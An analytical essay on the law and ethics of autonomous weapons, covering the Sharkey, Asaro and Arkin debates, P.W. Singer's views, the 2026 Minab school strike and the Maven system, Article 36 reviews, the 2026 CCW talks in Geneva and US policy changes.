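### Sharkey and Asaro against Arkin

Sharkey argued that robots lacked three things they would need to apply the principle of distinction. Their sensors could not separate civilians from combatants. Programmers had no definition of a civilian that they could turn into code, because Additional Protocol I defines civilians only as people who are not combatants. Robots also had no common sense or awareness of what was happening on the battlefield. The Israeli Harpy, for example, detects radar signals and dives at the source of any that its database does not list as friendly, but it cannot distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school.

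Sharkey divided proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to choose the weapon and aim that will do the least damage, and the US military already had software called "bugsplat" for this. Near a school of 200 children, such software might reduce the number killed to 50. The hard problem is whether to attack at all, which Sharkey thought only an accountable human commander could decide.

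Sharkey also objected to Arkin's vocabulary. Arkin had proposed giving robots a "guilt" variable, a number that would rise with each perceived violation until the robot stopped firing. Sharkey compared this to a thermostat and suggested "weapons disabler" as a more neutral name. He was right that the word "guilt" could mislead politicians and generals about what the machine can do, but a weapon that disables itself after repeated errors might still save lives.

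Asaro's objection would apply even to a robot that made fewer mistakes than any soldier. He argued that the law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, and also requires someone to consider the lives at stake before taking them. In his view, a machine cannot consider those lives on a person's behalf. If software became better than soldiers at recognizing civilians, he wrote, armies should use it to advise them. He added that remote control already keeps soldiers away from the danger that causes many of their mistakes, without letting a machine decide whom to kill.

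Arkin's 2010 paper predates these articles but partly answers them. He conceded that recognizing targets was an unsolved problem, but expected engineers to solve it. He argued against leaving the decisions to people by quoting a prediction that future weapons would be "too fast, too small, too numerous" for humans to direct. He also trusted remote control less than Asaro did. Abuses had occurred with human operators in charge of Predators and Reapers, and Arkin feared that killing from a great distance makes people forget that their targets are human.

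This is a good reply to the claim that distance solves the problem of human error, but it doesn't answer Asaro's main point. Arkin ultimately wanted to reduce civilian deaths, and Asaro did not think any reduction could justify handing the decision to a machine. No test result could settle their disagreement, though better technology could prove Sharkey wrong about what machines can recognize.

### What has changed since 2012

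Singer said in 2012 that artificial intelligence could not effectively tell an apple from a tomato, though any two-year-old could. An ordinary phone can now do this. He also said that an 80-year-old woman in a wheelchair and a T-80 tank are the same "zeros and ones" to a computer. This was a weak argument even then, because computers store everything as zeros and ones, including the things they can tell apart.

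Sharkey expected that within fifty years robots would gain only limited visual discrimination, and only in narrow circumstances. He also suspected that human-level discrimination, which requires common sense, might be impossible to compute. Language models can now produce arguments for both sides of Singer's sniper case, which makes that suspicion much harder to defend.

Better recognition helps less with Singer's other cases. A machine can identify a child, a spray can or an ambulance from camera images, but the images don't show who sent the child, what is hidden under the stretchers, or who is threatening the farmer. A soldier at the scene might not know either. Both have to rely on intelligence that others have collected, which may be out of date.

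### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, an air strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The US military was using the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform built on technology from the software company Palantir. The system helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By late November, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation. News organizations, citing American officials, had attributed the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

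The fullest account of what went wrong comes from American news reports of 19 September, summarized in Chinese in 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). American intelligence had identified the site as a military facility years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls and a soccer field. American analysts noticed the change in 2019, but they recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

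These reports describe an error in the military's records, which people wrongly expected the software to catch. They do not say that an autonomous weapon chose the school, or that image-recognition software mistook it for a barracks. The dispute is over who should have caught the error. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites a Ukrainian drone developer who saw the strike as an example of a familiar danger of "semi-autonomous warfare". The term fits only loosely, because Maven provides information and recommendations for people to review.

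Minab also differs from Singer's hard cases, because the law clearly forbids an army from knowingly bombing a working girls' school. The duty of precaution is the most important rule here. If the reports are accurate, it is hard to argue that verifying the target was infeasible, since the evidence was in commercial photographs and the government's own files.

The ethical governor would probably not have prevented the Minab strike. In Arkin's simulation, it protected the cemetery because its data showed a cemetery there. Given a record that listed the school as a military facility, it would have applied no prohibition. Arkin had hoped that machines would avoid errors like the one behind the Vincennes disaster by combining more information and not discarding information that contradicted earlier assumptions. At Minab, the contradictory information existed but was not in the main database, and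 some of the staff relied on the software to detect the error.

Minab also shows why a human decision may not be enough. A treaty that only required a person to launch each strike would not have helped the children there. Asaro had warned that a person who approves targets from a screen, without enough time or information, "may be no better than an automaton". Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small".

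More AI might help, since modern image recognition is well suited to comparing an old list of targets with recent satellite images. This use is close to the advisory role that Asaro recommended. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. But Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features to prevent such harm, and so do not get them. In his experience, civilian deaths often resulted from unchallenged false assumptions, and AI that merely copies existing procedures can make the same mistakes faster.

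Lewis thought it mattered more whether anyone checked the result afterwards than whether a human or a machine made the decision. Zhang (2026) reported in *Trump Shrugs Off Minab Strike That Killed Over 100 Children* that in July President Trump had dismissed the evidence of American responsibility for the strike as "AI", even though the Pentagon's investigators had found the United States responsible.

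## What should be regulated, and how early

Singer said the legality of a strike usually depends on the act, not the technology, and he thought people who complained about "drone strikes" often confused the two. His example in *Interview with Peter W. Singer* was the 2011 American strike in Yemen that killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an al-Qaeda preacher and US citizen. He said critics would still have objected if a piloted F-16 had carried out the strike instead of a Reaper drone.

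The same machine can also save lives. Singer said that by the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, aid organizations could use Twitter, crisis maps and drones to share where people were and what help they needed, a big advance on the response to the 2004 tsunami. He thought this raised questions, such as whether a charity should have something like an air force and who should own the information its aircraft collect. A ban on the aircraft would stop relief flights as well as air strikes, while rules about use can treat the two differently.

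### War zones and covert strikes

Singer saw the important distinction as between military strikes in a war zone and covert strikes outside one. The military had a clear chain of command, reporting procedures and courts for when things went wrong. Its soldiers also fired at people because of their actions. If a sniper is shooting at you, Singer said, it doesn't matter whether his name is Albert or Ahmed. For the covert strikes in Pakistan, a civilian intelligence agency chose targets by who they seemed to be and what threat they might pose, and in practice nobody faced legal consequences for mistakes.

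The contrast between action and identity is too simple. In an ordinary war, soldiers may attack a sleeping enemy soldier simply because he belongs to the enemy's forces. The ICRC's guidance extends this to members of armed groups whose continuous function is to fight. In many strikes in Pakistan, known as signature strikes, the CIA attacked men whose behavior resembled that of militants without knowing their names. The real difference is the evidence. Soldiers can see a uniform or a muzzle flash, but an agency has to infer from informants and surveillance that someone belongs to a militant group, and it may be wrong.

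It can also be unclear which law applies. In the International Review of the Red Cross, Casey-Maslen examined drone strikes under the law on when states may use force, IHL and human rights law. A strike can comply with one of these bodies of law and violate another. Outside an armed conflict, human rights law generally permits killing only when it is necessary to protect life from an imminent threat. The United States justified entering other countries by saying their governments were "unable or unwilling" to deal with a threat. The interviewers asked Singer what would happen if another country said the same about the United States. He replied with the F-16 comparison, which doesn't answer the question.

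A military chain of command also doesn't settle whether the people killed were lawful targets. The US military carries out the boat strikes openly, but the targets are accused smugglers far from any battlefield.

### Why autonomy might be different

Singer's F-16 comparison works because a person chooses the target in both cases. An autonomous weapon selects its own target, and the ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* points out that its users probably won't know who or what it will strike. A commander then cannot judge the particular attack, only how the weapon tends to behave in similar places. Whether its use is lawful therefore depends on a property of the weapon, its predictability.

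The law already prohibits some weapons, however carefully an army uses them. It bans chemical weapons and, for states that have joined the 1997 mine treaty, anti-personnel mines, which strike without anyone choosing the victim. According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), the UN and the ICRC also want to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects their operators cannot predict and those meant to target people.

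For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC recommends limits on the targets, duration, area, scale and situations of use, along with requirements for human involvement. These limits might allow a ship's automatic gun to shoot down missiles at sea, for example, but not near crowded shipping lanes. The International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2022) reported wide support for this approach. Most of the limits concern use, so the ICRC keeps much of Singer's distinction. It departs from him most clearly in its proposed ban on targeting people, which would apply even to a predictable weapon aimed at lawful combatants. That ban needs a moral argument like Asaro's, that a machine should not decide to kill.

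Singer saw part of the problem in *The Ethics of Killer Apps* (Journal of Military Ethics, 2010), where he treated autonomy as a form of distance. He wrote that distance, in time as well as space, makes the law harder to apply because the law concentrates on the commander on the scene. Brookings' *Can Drones and Viruses be Ethical Weapons?* (2014) summarized an interview he gave that year as a warning that growing autonomy raises new and difficult ethical questions.

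### The charge of lateness

Singer told the ICRC that humanitarians were reacting to weapons already in use and would therefore have less influence. The Predator had flown openly in 1995, yet he said none of the humanitarian organizations he approached for *Wired for War* were "ready or willing" to talk about such technologies.

Singer told the story more mildly in Big Think's *P.W. Singer on the Ethics of New Military Technologies*. He said that people at the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch had met him, and that someone at the Red Cross had asked how they could spend time on the law of robots when so much else was going wrong in the world. He called this a "completely valid answer", but replied that people could have said the same about atomic bombs in 1939 or 1944. The comparison is odd because the bomb was a military secret in 1944 and no aid organization could have prepared for it. The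 Predator is a better example, since anyone could read about it.

In 1995 the Predator was a reconnaissance aircraft, and the United States did not arm it until 2001. A lawyer who studied it in 1995 would have had to foresee both the missiles and a secret campaign in countries where the United States was not openly at war. Singer's claim that humanitarians were late is also in tension with his argument that legality depends on the strike and not on the aircraft. If that argument is right, they were late only if they failed to object when the covert strikes began.

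In his 2010 article, Singer listed seven obstacles to discussing the ethics of new weapons. He told the ICRC that one of the biggest was that experts stay within their own fields. He said a humanitarian lawyer among scientists feels as if everyone is speaking Finnish, and to the scientists the lawyer might as well be speaking Portuguese. One roboticist told him that discussing ethics meant putting on a philosopher's hat, "which I don't have". He also criticized lawyers for writing piles of articles about drones without having seen one or talked to anyone who flew them.

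Singer's best evidence was a 2009 survey of 25 leading figures in robotics, chosen by the industry's trade association. Sixty percent said they did not foresee any social, ethical or moral problems from unmanned systems. The sample is tiny. People who sell robots also have a financial reason to give that answer, so the survey supports another of Singer's seven obstacles, money, at least as well as the one he cites it for.

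Singer quoted the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers, who had watched colleagues move gradually into weapons work through successive grants. First the funder asks only for a military example in the proposal, then for an application the military needs, then for regular visits to commanders. Slow funding decisions also held back the critics. In 2010 a foundation officer told Singer that the board would know in "about 3 or 4 years" whether cybersecurity was important.

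Singer admired the Human Genome Project, which had set aside 5 percent of its annual budget for ethical, legal and social implications. By 2012 he was trying something similar for weapons. His team was asking scientists, heads of military laboratories and people at companies such as Google which new technologies were at the stage the Predator drone had reached in 1995. They wanted to know whether each would spread like the AK-47 or stay with a few states like the atomic bomb, how militaries would use it, and how an enemy might defeat it. Singer would then take the answers to ethicists, humanitarian lawyers, religious leaders and journalists.

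This is a sensible way to find questions early, but it gives nobody the power to act on the answers. Working across fields doesn't guarantee that others will take the work seriously either. Arkin, an engineer, had tried to turn the law of war into code, and Singer dismissed the result as vapourware.

### The check that already exists

Article 36 reviews already do part of what Singer wanted. According to The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict*, reviewers first ask whether a treaty or customary law specifically prohibits the weapon. If not, they test it against general rules, such as the bans on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or cannot be aimed at a military target. The review must cover both the weapon and how an army intends to use it, and the ICRC holds that a significant modification requires a new review.

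In the same issue as Singer's interview, Alan Backstrom, an engineer, and Ian Henderson argued that modern weapons are too complex for lawyers to review alone. Lawfare's *Alan Backstrom and Ian Henderson on New Capabilities in Warfare* describes Henderson as the author of a major treatise on targeting law. They argued that developers need to know the legal rules, and lawyers need to know how soldiers will use the weapon so that they can write workable limits into its instructions. For example, if tests show that a target-recognition system is reliable in open desert but not in towns, the lawyer could approve it for the desert only. Backstrom and Henderson also warned that secrecy can keep the lawyer, the engineer and the operator from seeing the same information. Singer described the same problem of disconnected fields, which here affects a review that the law requires.

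The system is weak in practice. The Protocol binds 174 states, but in 2006 only nine had confirmed to the ICRC that they had a procedure for such reviews. The ICRC's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I* notes that other parties can ask to be informed about a state's procedures, and that few states are known to have any. Lawyers are still working out the basics for AI. Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026) examines whether the duty is customary law, which would bind states outside the Protocol. It also examines who must carry out a review and what it must cover.

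Even a perfect Article 36 review would probably not have satisfied Singer. When the United States put missiles on the Predator, a reviewer would have asked whether the aircraft could hit lawful targets accurately, and it could. The review would not have covered the questions Singer cared about, such as whether to strike in Pakistan and who should authorize the strikes.

### Blinding lasers

Singer also complained that humanitarians spent their energy on the wrong issues. While researching child soldiers, he had found reports that gave Western armies' recruitment of a few hundred 17-and-a-half-year-olds as much attention as the abduction of tens of thousands of children aged 12 and under. He thought blinding lasers had also attracted far more discussion than their impact deserved.

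The lasers are a poor example. States banned them in 1995 with a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which they now discuss autonomous weapons. The lasers had little impact at the time of the debate because no army had yet used them in battle, and the ban was meant to prevent that use. Singer wanted humanitarians to act before a weapon was in use, and here they did. His point about limited resources still stands, since a campaign can waste years on a weapon that armies would never have adopted. But if nobody has used the weapon, the number of victims cannot show whether the campaign was a waste.

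Campaigners against autonomous weapons later took the 1995 ban on blinding lasers as their model, but armies gave up little under that ban. The protocol covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, so armies can still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. Engineers can, by contrast, add autonomy to almost any weapon, and the most powerful armies want it.

### From *Losing Humanity* to Geneva

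In November 2012, less than seven months after Singer's interview, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons before armies acquired them. Human Rights Watch and other groups, including ICRAC, launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. Diplomats discussed the subject at the UN Human Rights Council that year, and the CCW's member states then agreed to begin their own talks.

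The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012, two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared. The Federation of American Scientists described its purpose as reducing failures that could lead to unintended attacks, whether from human error, faulty code or enemy hacking. The directive also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't ban anything. When the Pentagon revised it in January 2023, the official in charge, Michael Horowitz, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new version an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks.

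In Geneva, the organization Article 36, named after the rule, proposed something close to Singer's remedy. Article 36 (2017) suggested that CCW states use both technical and political expertise to examine new science with military uses early, in support of national weapons reviews. The ICRC did not recommend new binding rules on autonomous weapons until May 2021, ten years after its report to governments had raised the subject, and that delay is some of the best evidence for Singer's charge.

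Pressure for a treaty then grew. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, asked states to finish negotiating one by 2026, as Northeast Herald's *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported. That autumn 164 states supported a resolution on the subject in the UN General Assembly, according to the ICRC (2024). Guterres and Spoljaric repeated their appeal in August 2026, saying in ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* that weapons were developing at "record speed" and that the gap between the technology and its regulation had widened. Singer made the same complaint in 2012, when he said that technology advances exponentially and law at a glacial pace.

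The CCW's 128 member states met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. The ICRC had judged the draft text from years of expert talks a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries led the push for a binding agreement, and the campaign counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it. But the CCW decides by consensus, and JURIST reported that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia held that existing law was enough and raised procedural objections.

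The states agreed that their expert group would spend 2027 and 2028 on the "elaboration" of an "international instrument". The conference's president, Julien Thöni, said in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". The states will decide only after drafting whether the text will be binding. Switzerland, which chaired the meeting, called the agreement a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty, and campaigners called the result "watered-down".

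Singer's diagnosis does not explain this outcome well. Lawyers, soldiers, engineers and diplomats have been discussing autonomous weapons at the CCW for more than a decade, and the governments that refuse a treaty understand the technology as well as anyone. Governments disagree because they expect different gains and losses from a ban. The speed of technology doesn't explain the outcome either, because any one of the 128 states could have blocked an agreement however slowly the weapons were developing.

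The split also fits poorly with Singer's account of culture. When asked whether countries such as China, Russia and India approached the ethics of technology differently, he talked about Japan and South Korea. He said Western stories since the 1920s play *R.U.R.* have shown robots as servants who rebel, while Japan's Astro Boy is a hero and Shinto allows that a robot, like a rock or a stream, has a soul. He added that Samsung had made a television commercial for an armed robot, and that he could not imagine Apple doing the same. His 2010 article reported that South Korea sent two robotic sniper rifles to Iraq in 2004 with little public debate. Such cultural differences may help explain who buys a companion robot for an elderly parent. In Geneva, however, Austria, Belgium and Ireland wanted a treaty that the United States resisted. Western culture cannot account for either position, and whether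 a country has the technology is a better guide to which side it takes.

### American policy in 2026

The United States has meanwhile tried to update its rules faster. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum giving the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requiring a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed schedule for revision. Regular reviews could address Singer's complaint that rules fall behind, but they also give a government more chances to loosen the rules. The memorandum's stated aim, as the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego quoted it, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect American and allied forces if the revision cut testing or weakened human judgment.

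Senators wanted to put some of the existing safeguards into law. The Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the text does not explain what human judgment would look like. The bill would also make the Pentagon report to Congress any incidents involving autonomous weapons.

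Proposals still differ on what the rules should cover. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favors updating the existing definitions, while CSIS would treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Software like Maven is not an autonomous weapon under the 2012 definition, so a ban limited to such weapons would not cover it. The CSIS approach could cover it, and would blur Singer's distinction between a weapon and its use.

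On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. Despite the name, its mission covers "unmanned capabilities" in general, including remotely piloted aircraft. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants it operating by 1 October 2027, more than a year before the Geneva experts are due to finish. Congress must authorize a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if the legislation does not pass.
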